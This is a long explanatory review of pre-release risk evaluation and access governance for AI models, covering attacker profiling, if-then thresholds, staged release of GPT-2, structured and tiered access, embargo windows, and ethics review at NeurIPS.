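The same model may be useless to one person and very helpful to another, so a test result depends on which users the evaluators had in mind. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that they were often vague about this. Magic's policy described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies referred to "well-resourced" actors without defining the term, and some described no attacker at all.

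Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Where possible, Zhang based the levels on real cases, such as a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money.

Two of Zhang's invented attacker profiles show why the details matter. One is a lone graduate researcher with access to a university laboratory, very little money and several months to work. This person already knows the science, so a quiz about biological facts would show little about how much the model helps. Evaluators should instead recruit people with expertise and test whether the model helps them plan. The other is a group of five criminals who want to break into computer systems quickly. They have decent technical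 skills but know little about their target, so evaluators should check whether the model fills that gap. A policy that called both "moderately capable" would hide the difference. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, who work on biosecurity at MIT and the research group SecureBio, had earlier asked the US standards agency for tests that cover a diverse set of attackers.

Profiling matters most for open weights because the attacker may be able to retrain the model. If the profile includes that skill, evaluators have to fine-tune the model before they test it. Evo's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect people. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but evaluators would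 have learned little about the fine-tuned model by testing the original.

Zhang proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles before seeing any test results, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. An outside auditor would check that the tests matched the profiles, and a public registry would record both. This would prevent developers from responding to a bad result by lowering the attacker's assumed skill. The scheme, which Zhang built from existing literature, is untried, and major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly not published attacker profiles to build on.

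### If-then commitments

Developers can also decide in advance what they will do about the results. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated precaution if a model's tested ability crosses a stated threshold. Many large AI companies have adopted such policies, particularly since a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A developer might limit a model to verified users if it crosses a low threshold, and keep it from the public altogether if it crosses a high one. Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model kept from the public because of its hacking abilities.

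Setting thresholds early matters because a team that has spent a year on a model will want to release it, and without a threshold almost any score can seem acceptable. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose the thresholds and precautions before they train the model.

A good threshold is hard to write. Pannu and colleagues compare two early examples. An Anthropic policy set its limit at a 25% gain in accuracy over using Google alone, measured on advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. The limit was precise, but Anthropic didn't disclose the questions, so outsiders could not judge what the gain meant. OpenAI's highest threshold described the danger in words, including "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone create a known threat. Everyone can read this description, but two evaluators might disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

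Zhang adds that the effectiveness of these policies is largely untested, and that companies may not keep to them under pressure. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, an August 2026 paper that applies the if-then approach to biology, recommends continuous assessment because models improve, datasets grow and laboratories become more automated. Continuous assessment suits hosted models better than open-weight models.

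### An invented example from threat to decision

Suppose a university group has designed a model to train on viral genomes and wants to post the weights. This example and its numbers are invented.

The group worries that the model could help someone predict which changes would let a virus infect a new host. It assumes the attacker is a trained biologist with some experience of fine-tuning, six months and $20,000. It uses bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, as a harmless proxy. The test has 200 questions based on published experiments that the group has kept out of the training data. In each question, the model must pick out the one phage variant that can infect a new strain of bacteria. The best existing free software gets 40% right.

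Before training starts, the group and an outside adviser agree on a rule. If the model scores above 55% after fine-tuning, the group will keep the weights and let approved researchers use a hosted version. Otherwise, the group will post the weights. They set the 15-point margin by judging how much extra help would add seriously to what people can already do.

The finished model scores 46%. The group then spends $20,000 fine-tuning it, as the attacker might, and the score rises to 58%. Under the rule, the group keeps the weights private, but it would have posted them if it had tested only the finished model.

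The 58% score is imprecise because the test had only 200 questions. Its standard error is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 65%. That range includes the threshold. The same score on 2,000 questions would narrow the range to about 56% to 60%, and the model would clearly be above the threshold. The rule should therefore also cover doubtful cases. Nobody can take back open weights, so it makes sense to withhold them until a larger test gives a clear result.

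Skill with phages also may not carry over to viruses that infect people, and adding more questions would not settle whether it does. If it doesn't, the group has restricted a harmless model. A model that does badly on phages could also still be dangerous.

### Who would pay for the tests

Even this modest example requires $20,000, an outside adviser and someone who knows which abilities to worry about. Dinan and colleagues noted that methods for measuring and reducing harm may not exist yet, or may be impractical for small labs. A thorough test can cost far more. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning of open models costs $1 million to $10 million, and cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers spent more on computing. So a lab with little money is more likely to miss a dangerous ability and pass its own model.

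Most academic teams would avoid the expense under the narrow scope that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. But that scope could still include small university teams that train models on sensitive data, and those teams would need help.

Shared test suites are the easiest form of help to provide, since one group writes the tests and everyone else runs them. Dinan and colleagues gave theirs away, and the UK institute has published free software for evaluating language models. For biology, Bloomfield and colleagues want officials and experts to maintain a standard set of tests and update it often. But a detailed test for a dangerous ability may itself contain dangerous information, and some companies have kept their tests secret for that reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure private system through which developers could share tests with each other and with governments. This would help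 universities little unless they could join. Progress has been slow, and *From prompts to genomes*, published in October 2026, was still proposing capability assessments and safety benchmarks for models that design genomes.

Outside evaluators could supply the expertise. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, report that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing in July 2024 how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with standard biology experiments. Most such work, however, has concerned language models. According to the 2025 paper on capabilities of concern, there was at the time no known published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences. Evaluators would also have to work fast, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the government should fund the reviews well enough to avoid long delays.

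The remaining issue is funding. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford to build systems that match access to a model's risk, and that government funders would have to support them. The same reasoning applies to the tests those systems depend on. A grant could cover testing as it covers computing, but the funder would need to know at the outset which projects require it. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, argue for a review at that stage, before anyone trains the model.

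## The case for staged and controlled access

Supporters of staged and controlled access treat release as a range of choices. A developer whose model fails a safety test could publish a weaker version first, give the full version only to approved scientists, or keep the model on its own computers and answer requests from outside. Withholding the model entirely would lose whatever good it could do, so supporters want developers to look for a combination of these options that preserves most of the benefit and makes misuse harder.

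### The options for a release

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists options for releasing research on synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio and video that a computer has generated or altered. It appeared in the year that OpenAI held back GPT-2. The options differ in content, timing and distribution. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not recommend any one of them, but they thought that arguing over "open" or "closed" release polarised researchers and hid most of the alternatives.

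Content is what the developer releases, whether a program that anyone can run, a version that others can modify, the source code, the training data, the trained model, or just a paper. The choice affects who could misuse the research, since a scammer with no technical skill could use a finished voice-cloning program but not the code and data behind it. Ovadya and Whittlestone also count ideas for harmful uses as content, because publicity about voice-cloning fraud could inspire someone who had never thought of it.

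A developer can time a release in several ways. It can publish at once, or set a later date to give others time to prepare, as security researchers do with software flaws. It can reconsider the risk at fixed intervals, such as every two months, or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. It can also release successively more powerful versions, an approach called staged release.

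Distribution means who receives the model. The developer can offer it to the public or consider each request separately. An auditor could also approve people and organisations for a "safety level", which would let them use everything at that level without applying each time. Research groups could form trusted communities that share a private repository. In 2019 researchers with a sensitive model usually had to vet applicants themselves, often by looking them up on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted someone to fund a vetting system that many groups could use.

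A developer can combine these options. For example, a university group might publish its paper now, send the code to audited laboratories in two months, and post the weights once another group has released something similar.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman sorted systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face and had earlier worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI.

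| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement, at most | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use more of the system over time | Whether and when to take the next step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type a request and receive a result | Who uses it, and for what | Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune | The same, with limits on the number of requests | GPT-3 |
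| Downloadable | Run and modify the model | At most, who may download it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data and other components | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

Staged release does not fit neatly on this scale because it describes a schedule, while the other levels describe what people can do with the model. A developer could release a model in stages and end at any of the other levels.

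More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. Control is incomplete at the more closed levels too, since users can share a password or attack a model with carefully chosen requests. Approving each person who downloads a model is particularly unreliable, because recipients can pass on the file. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image model Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers restricted downloads worthwhile because they provide some barrier.

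She also found that developers released fewer language models openly after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, were mostly still near the open end of the scale. Large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. This pattern could reflect concern about risk, but commercial secrecy could also explain it.

Liang and colleagues would have developers widen access, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then to the general public, only when certain conditions are met. Some conditions concern the model, such as its results on safety evaluations, and others concern the outside world, such as which similar models already exist. For example, before the public gets access, the model should pass a safety standard and researchers should have had time to study it. Liang and colleagues do not say what the standard should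 be or how long the study should last. They want the developer to remain responsible after public release by giving users a public way to report faults and notifying them of changes.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article, according to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019). OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and key parts of the dataset, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

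OpenAI released the rest in stages over nine months. The sizes here are the ones it first announced, but it later corrected the three smaller figures to 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 117 million parameters | OpenAI published a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | OpenAI offered the two larger versions to selected partners working on defences, and published a basic method for detecting GPT-2's text |
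| August 20 | 762 million | OpenAI reported on its work with outside researchers |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) | OpenAI published its findings |

The first announcement divided AI researchers. Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University saw GPT-2 as a routine advance that other strong laboratories would soon match, which would make withholding it pointless. Few people had yet made a careful case for releasing the model, so an essay on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), set one out. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

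Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argues that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It was responding to the common objection that society had already coped with Photoshop.

Several groups followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover and at first withheld the large version. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and the start-up AI21 Labs released a text generator only in a size that others had already published. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that a developer named Adam King put the released versions of GPT-2 on a website where anyone could try them.

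Lipton was right that others could match GPT-2. Connor Leahy, whom Crootof describes as a "curious hacker", built his own copy of the full model and planned to publish it, but decided not to so that he could help establish norms for responsible release. He later co-founded EleutherAI, which publishes open models. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original more than two months later.

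OpenAI's partners spent the nine months studying how people might use the model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the full model, since people already had the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone.

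By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. The finding is inconclusive, because the delay might have prevented misuse or there might have been little to prevent. The stages produced useful research, and OpenAI could have stopped if a partner had found something alarming. But by then a determined person could already have used the copy from Brown.

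### Letting people use a model without giving it to them

OpenAI lost control of each version of GPT-2 when it posted the weights. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposes a form of release that avoids this. Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild or alter it. Companies that make synthetic DNA do something similar when they screen orders and send customers only the finished product.

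Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI decided which versions to release, but could not control how people used them. Holding back the larger versions was also imprecise, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless work.

He argues that any information about a dual-use tool that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with their chatbot DialoGPT, which often produced offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a complete model.

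An interface such as an API gives the developer several kinds of control, starting with who uses the model and why. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could refuse applicants who want to use it for diagnosis, instead of trying to remove medical texts from the training data. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-3, which it offered through an API from 2020. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged uncertain cases, such as writing social media posts, individually.

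The developer can also monitor how people use the model. If a customer promised to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, the developer can check whether the requests match the promise and block the customer if they don't. If an ability turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can withdraw it from everyone. Limiting the number of requests makes it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers, a practice researchers call "model stealing".

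Shevlane considers similar controls for models that run on the user's own computer. Researchers have encrypted weights so that a model works well only with a secret key, and designed models that stop working properly if someone changes the weights. He calls this "an uphill struggle" but sometimes necessary, since a self-driving car, for example, can't depend on a constant internet connection.

Structured access makes some research harder. With an ordinary API, scientists can see a model's outputs but not the internal workings they need for interpretability research. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it and return the results. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. The developer could also check proposed fine-tuning before allowing it. Liang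 and colleagues propose letting researchers work directly with the weights on computers the developer controls, which would also save universities the cost of running a large model.

These arrangements could support much of the research that people now do with open weights, but only while the developer cooperates. A company can refuse a study that might embarrass it, or retire the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

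Many academics can't afford to run such a service for their own models, as Jamie Yassif told the National Academies workshop. Shevlane proposes a shared repository for models from many developers, which he calls a "GitHub for structured access". The repository's own expert body would decide who could use each model, apply the same standards to all models, and check that users complied. This would give small laboratories a realistic alternative to posting weights or publishing nothing. The repository would also need long-term funding and very good security, because one break-in could expose many models at once.

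### Tiers for biological tools

A shared repository would suit biological models well, because academic groups build many of them and the precautions needed differ from model to model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, argued for managed access to biological AI tools in 2024 and published a framework for it in 2026. The general approach is to match access to risk. A tool that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins could stay open to everyone, while one that could help someone make a virus more transmissible might be available only to people whose identity, employer and purpose the custodian had checked.

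*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of access for advanced general-purpose models, under which most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it. Some future models might be too dangerous to publish in any tier, and the authors accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

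The restricted tier is modeled on controlled access to medical data. The US database dbGaP holds data linking people's genes to their health, and UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Scientists must apply to use either one, explain their research and follow security rules. A leak from a medical database violates the privacy of the people in it, but a leaked model could help someone harm people who have no connection to the research. A custodian might therefore reasonably demand more protection for a dangerous model than for patient records.

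Custodians can reduce the risk of leaks by not sending out copies. In a trusted research environment, approved scientists log in to a secure system and analyse sensitive data there. They can take away their results, usually after staff have checked them, but not the data. *Beyond the Binary* recommends a similar arrangement, which it calls a sandbox, for models. A vaccine researcher could bring viral sequences to the sandbox, run the model on them there and leave with the predictions.

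Checking what leaves the system may be harder with a biological model than with medical records. Staff can learn to recognise a table that might identify a patient, but they can't easily tell what a newly designed protein will do from its sequence. The custodian would have to screen the designs with imperfect software, limit users to certain tasks, or rely mainly on choosing trustworthy users.

Tiers also need common thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to post. A careful developer then puts itself at a disadvantage by restricting its model, while the public gets little protection. The paper calls for government AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and tests, preferably together, because people can download an open model in any country. For some models, developers could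 support the release decision with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

### A temporary embargo

Restrictions on access can be temporary. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, propose that outsiders use a model to strengthen defences against a dangerous ability after a developer or evaluator discovers it and before the model becomes widely available. They call this period the "embargo window".

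Their argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but people know little about its effects at that stage. By the time they have good evidence, the technology has spread and become difficult to control. An embargo is useful because it falls between these stages, when the developer has a finished model to test and can still decide who receives it.

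The embargo would begin when a test showed that a model had a specific ability, such as making a sensitive task much easier, getting around an existing safeguard, or combining biological reasoning with the capacity to carry out a series of steps by itself. Trump and colleagues don't want a model's brand name or a company's press release to trigger an embargo. If everyone knows which ability caused it, the developer can restrict that ability alone and lift the restriction more easily later. Evaluators would also have to account for abilities that fine-tuning on more data could add, as with Evo.

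Trump and colleagues consider deciding who gets early access the hardest part. They want to include public-health agencies, companies that screen DNA orders, biosafety specialists, independent auditors, relevant academic groups, and qualified institutions outside the developer's country. Biological expertise is spread across many hospitals, universities and laboratories, so a small group of large companies would miss much of it. Scientists in regions likely to suffer from an outbreak should also take part.

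A written plan would set out at the start how the embargo ends, including the ability that caused concern, the groups invited to study it, the evidence needed for release, and who has authority to judge that evidence. The embargo might end when auditors finish their work, DNA companies update their screening, a laboratory validates a diagnostic procedure, the developer changes its access policy, or the remaining risks are explained publicly. Trump and colleagues prefer conditions like these to a fixed period. The US executive order of June 2026, which concerns cybersecurity, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, but assessing a biological risk can take weeks or months.

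Trump and colleagues want public reporting on embargoes, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether an embargo had improved public safety or only protected the developer. The developer and auditors would publish the types of ability that trigger an embargo, their methods, their rules on conflicts of interest, the conditions for release, the overall results and which defences had changed. They would leave out details that would help an attacker. Trump and colleagues describe this as a bargain in which the developer gets temporary secrecy and the public gets useful work and an account of it.

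They suggest starting with small trials. One would test whether a model can produce designs that DNA screening misses, and give screening companies time to update their software. Others would test how useful the model is for detecting diseases and developing treatments. These trials would also show whether participants can finish useful work before the model, or a rival to it, becomes public.

The proposal's written plan must name someone with authority to end the embargo, but the article does not specify who that should be or what happens if a developer ignores the decision. A university group also faces the risk that a competitor may publish first while it waits. Funders and journals would probably have to give credit for embargoed work, or researchers would have a strong reason not to look too closely for dangerous abilities.

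### Who chooses the recipients

In 2026 several companies restricted their most capable models, and they had stronger evidence for doing so than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that many in the industry had dismissed OpenAI's warning, whereas Anthropic could cite thousands of software flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, which was meant to help defenders, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

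OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in the same month. On April 16 it also announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that performed much better in biology and chemistry than its public models at the time. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that OpenAI initially reserved it for "qualified customers" in a "trusted access program". A later programme, Rosalind Biodefense, serves selected developers and government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI promised to limit use to authorised people and approved work, and to share general findings when this would not create new risks.

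These programmes resemble the arrangements that Shevlane and others proposed, except that the company makes nearly all the decisions. It judges how dangerous its own model is, chooses who may use it, and decides when to let in more people. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), no company has enough staff, money or expertise to do this alone. Any company that tries will overlook something, and if it overlooks a flaw in the software of a hospital or power grid, people who had no part in the decision will suffer.

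Companies also have commercial reasons to describe a model as dangerous, since this can attract attention and justify keeping it secret. Crootof calls this the "pretext problem". She suggests that developers explain what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the explanation is credible. Public claims can at least prompt others to check them. Schneier on Security reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This casts some doubt on how exceptional Mythos was, though finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it.

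Even an honest company may give access to the wrong people, because the easiest organisations for it to trust are those it already knows, such as its large customers and the government agencies it has contracts with. Trump and colleagues warn that such choices would reproduce existing privilege and could turn biological research into a hierarchy. They would instead choose participants by their role, competence and accountability. By those criteria, a public-health laboratory in a poor country could have a stronger claim to access than a large technology company.

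Supporters of open release would avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the weights. Shevlane replies that this lets each user do what they like with the model but gives them no say over how others use it. The least powerful people also don't necessarily gain the most from a technology that everyone can have. Employers can use AI to monitor their workers, for example, but workers can't demand to monitor their employers. His argument is strongest for tools like these, which work best for people who already have authority, and weaker for a general-purpose model that a small company or a poorly funded laboratory could use to compete with a larger one.

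Shevlane would keep controlled access but take some decisions away from developers. Governments could set rules about which abilities to offer and to whom, and require companies to admit outside researchers. Independent civil society organisations could set the standards instead. Liang and colleagues propose a more modest step, a review board that would advise on each researcher's request but leave the final decision to the developer.

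## The case for review by boards, conferences and journals

When Liang and colleagues proposed their review board in May 2022, developers of large models had very different release policies. Some published their models broadly, while Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree on a single policy, but they objected to each developer deciding alone.

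Liang and colleagues had two main reasons for supporting review. The first was that one careless release can harm people who had no say in it. The second was that nobody knew how serious the risks were, so developers would learn more by pooling their experience than by discovering the same harms separately. Liang and colleagues also objected to the way people in AI sometimes use "democratising" to mean giving everyone access. They saw democracy as governing together through fair procedures, so they cared more about how a community should choose a release policy than about which policy was best.

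Other supporters of shared review would rely on conferences and journals, which already have reviewers and can refuse a paper.

### A board for access requests

The board that Liang and colleagues proposed would consider requests from outside researchers who want to study a developer's model. Its work would have five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
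2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the aims of the study, the kind of access it needs and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, including one from the developer. They can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
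5. If the developer approves the proposal, it gives the researcher access.

Reviewers would consider the study's scientific merit, its importance and how carefully the researcher had planned for possible harm. They could also negotiate the type of access, so someone who asked for a model's weights might get API access instead. A researcher who had sent a similar proposal to another developer would have to link to it so that the reviewers could coordinate.

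Liang and colleagues thought it easier to decide whether a particular researcher should have a certain kind of access to a particular model than to write a general rule. Norms would then develop from many such decisions, much as judges in some countries develop the law through individual cases.

The board's members would need to understand the technology and its effects on society. They would come from universities, companies and civil society, and from a range of demographic groups. The public would not trust a board that developers dominated, but a board with no developers might lose touch with practice and achieve little.

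The developer would not have to follow the board's recommendation, so the plan depends on other people knowing when the developer overrules it. Liang and colleagues wanted openness unless someone had a compelling reason for confidentiality, but they let the board decide whether to publish the proposals, the reviews and the reviewers' names. If the board kept a review private, a company would have little reason to fear criticism for ignoring it.

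A voluntary board suits developers who want advice, but it can do much less about the careless release that Liang and colleagues feared, because the developer responsible need not take part. Liang and colleagues also limited the board to research access, so it would not review a company's plans to offer a model to the public as a product. They named the ethics review at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, and a Stanford board that reviews grant proposals as examples to learn from.

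### Six recommendations from the Partnership on AI

A year earlier, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) had made two recommendations each to researchers, their managers and their publishers. The Partnership is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. In two years of meetings, it found that some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

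| Group | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more in papers | State the paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing it took |
| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | Hold seminars and talk to people in other fields |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Raise them while a project is still an idea |
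| Research leaders | Commend people who identify risks | Support staff who fear losing funding or a publication |
| Conferences and journals | Add consequences to peer review | Judge whether the authors have thought about them seriously |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review of risk | Have experts from several fields examine the papers that reviewers flag |

The Partnership wanted the effort to match the size of the advance. A paper reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the risks, while a paper reporting a breakthrough would include its own. That discussion would focus on what the paper made newly possible, so that every paper on face recognition didn't repeat the same paragraph about surveillance. The figure for computing would help a reviewer estimate what an attacker would need to build a similar model.

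Under the last two recommendations, ordinary reviewers would judge how well authors had discussed the consequences of their work, as they already judge how well authors know earlier research. A separate panel would decide whether the paper was dangerous, because authors would stop listing risks if reviewers rejected papers for them. The panel would first look for a way to publish, such as cutting some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

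The Partnership acknowledged several risks. Companies might discuss minor risks to draw attention away from their main business. Researchers might play down their contribution to avoid discussing its consequences. A good discussion of misuse could give attackers ideas, though authors could show reviewers the full text and publish a shorter version. If the process became a formality, researchers would resent it and might distrust better proposals too.

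### What NeurIPS has tried

NeurIPS has put several of these ideas into practice, some before the Partnership published its list. In 2020 it required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the conference gave them only limited guidance.

NeurIPS did not reject papers for a poor impact statement alone, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of these papers and accepted seven others on condition that the authors revise their impact statement or remove problematic data.

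The next year, NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist for authors, which borrowed from existing work on reproducibility and on documenting datasets and models. In the accompanying guidance, NeurIPS told authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm they foresaw, and gave "gated release of models" as an example. In 2023 the conference added a code of ethics, which says authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

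NeurIPS flagged 502 papers for ethics review in 2023, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 474, or 4.37%, in 2022. The chairs of the ethics review took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but a change in procedure could also explain it. In 2023, reviewers of ordinary papers had to name at least one area of concern to flag a paper, whereas in 2022 they had flagged 80 papers without naming any. Of the 395 ordinary papers flagged in 2023, reviewers marked only 76 for inappropriate applications and impact, the category closest to misuse, compared with 122 for discrimination or bias and 91 for privacy or security.

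In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round, mainly for papers that the main reviewers flag. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, checks whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough about it, and then advises the people who decide on the paper. Under the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is. When this happened in the past, the conference gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

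NeurIPS does not publicly identify the papers its reviewers flag, and it lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects people from suspicion over concerns that may prove groundless. But other researchers can learn little from decisions they cannot see, and Liang and colleagues were counting on visible decisions to create norms.

### How authors answer the safeguards question

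By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions, one of which asked whether the paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators or scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or "not applicable" and add a justification. NeurIPS tells authors that many papers need no safeguards and that effective ones are hard to provide, but advises them to make a good-faith effort.

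Authors can easily dismiss the NeurIPS question about safeguards. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answers that it is not applicable and adds, "none of that applies to our paper". That is probably correct for a paper about benchmarks, but a paper releasing a risky model could include the same sentence. Answering "no" would seldom hurt a paper's chances either, since under the reviewer handbook a "no" to some questions is typically not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS wants to reward authors for being open about possible harms, much as the Partnership on AI recommended, but this lets authors admit to having no safeguards and still publish.

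*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the impact statements from all the papers at NeurIPS 2020. About 10% effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. Authors wrote more about good effects than bad ones.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, studied 234 checklists that authors voluntarily submitted for checking before the 2024 conference. Authors answered yes to most questions, but a significant portion chose "not applicable" for the one on safeguards. Many of them may have been right, since a mathematical proof, for example, needs no safeguards. These volunteers were probably more conscientious than the average author.

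Language research has a similar checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences in that field, also suggests gated release as a precaution. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklist answers from one of those conferences, EMNLP 2025, and found that authors reported following the ethical and societal items less often than the others.

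Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could review the checklist answers. It read each paper and commented on every item. Over 70% of the authors who answered a follow-up survey found it useful, but there were only 78 responses. For 14 of the 15 questions, GPT-4's scores varied less when it reread the same paper than they did between papers. The exception was the question on whether the research followed the code of ethics, where the two kinds of variation were about equal. Authors could also raise their scores by having AI rewrite their justifications, even with invented claims. Newer models may be more consistent, but any system that reads only the paper and the checklist cannot verify what the authors say their model can do.

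### Why a sound model can be unsafe

The first eight questions in the NeurIPS checklist concern the quality of the research, such as whether the claims match the results and whether other people could repeat the experiments. Some other checklists deal mainly with validity, meaning whether a study's results support its claims. REFORMS covers research that uses machine learning to reach scientific conclusions, and TRIPOD+AI covers medical models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. A safety reviewer looks at many of the same stages of development but asks different questions about them.

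| Stage | What a validity checklist covers | What a safety reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from, and whether they suit the model's purpose | Whether the data could teach the model a dangerous ability |
| Testing | Whether the results hold for cases outside the training data | What a hostile user could make the model do, including by fine-tuning it |
| Release | Whether others can get what they need to repeat the work | Who should receive the weights, and with what safeguards |

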